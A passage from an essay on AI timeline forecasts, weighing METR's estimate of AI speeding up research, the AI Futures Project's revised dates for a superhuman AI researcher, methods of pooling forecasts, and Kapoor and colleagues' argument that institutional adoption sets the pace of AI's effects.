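Each of these numbers is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.1 and 2.5. At the low end, there is almost no speed-up to explain. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence that growth in computing power can't account for the speed-up.

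The forecasters' own record is also a reason for caution. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Their revised model keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and its median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. That date comes from a small tail of the old model, which nobody had much reason to trust before METR's report.

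The simpler methods give better evidence because they don't depend on that model. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress, or the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, gives dates in the second half of 2027, while extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Many forecasters moved their dates in the same two weeks, but they were mostly responding to one report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

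Pooling this forecast with the panel's takes some guesswork, because the panel gave no figure for 2027 and what it meant by AGI isn't quite the same as AI that can do all white-collar work. Suppose it would give such AI a 2% chance by then. With equal weights, that and the AI Futures Project's 50% give 26% if we average the probabilities, or 12.5% if we take the geometric mean of the odds, as in the example at the start. The 26% fits better here because the two sides disagree about how the world works, specifically whether AI research will speed itself up, and the gap between them isn't random error. Averaging the dates would be worse than either method, since 2027 and 2050 average to 2038 or 2039, which neither side has any particular reason to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground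 between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Institutions as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the day of the AI Futures Project's revision. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found faster ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

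They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When their team had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. This makes it harder to judge AI forecasts by the historical record, because nearly every milestone that came sooner than expected had a clear test of success. A game has a winner, a protein has a measured shape, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Folding laundry is closer to the open-ended kind, and it has taken longer than AI researchers expected in 2016.

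The evidence on adoption is mixed. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which fits the view that building physical things takes longer than forecasters expect. But forecasters underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by almost half, and the share of work done with AI also exceeded most predictions. Revenue can grow quickly while hospitals, courts and schools change little, so these figures don't refute the argument for slow adoption, but they make the slowest versions of it less likely.

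As a forecast of effects, this position is compatible with an early date for a superhuman researcher. If such a system arrived in 2028 and adoption took another 10 to 20 years, the large economic effects would come between 2038 and 2048. Weighting the AI Futures Project against Kapoor and colleagues as if they were answering the same question would therefore lose information. The people building and testing the models are the insiders on how soon an AI will do a given research task, while doctors, regulators and economists who study adoption are the insiders on how soon hospitals will rely on it. A good record of forecasting test scores is very little evidence of how far to trust any of them on adoption.
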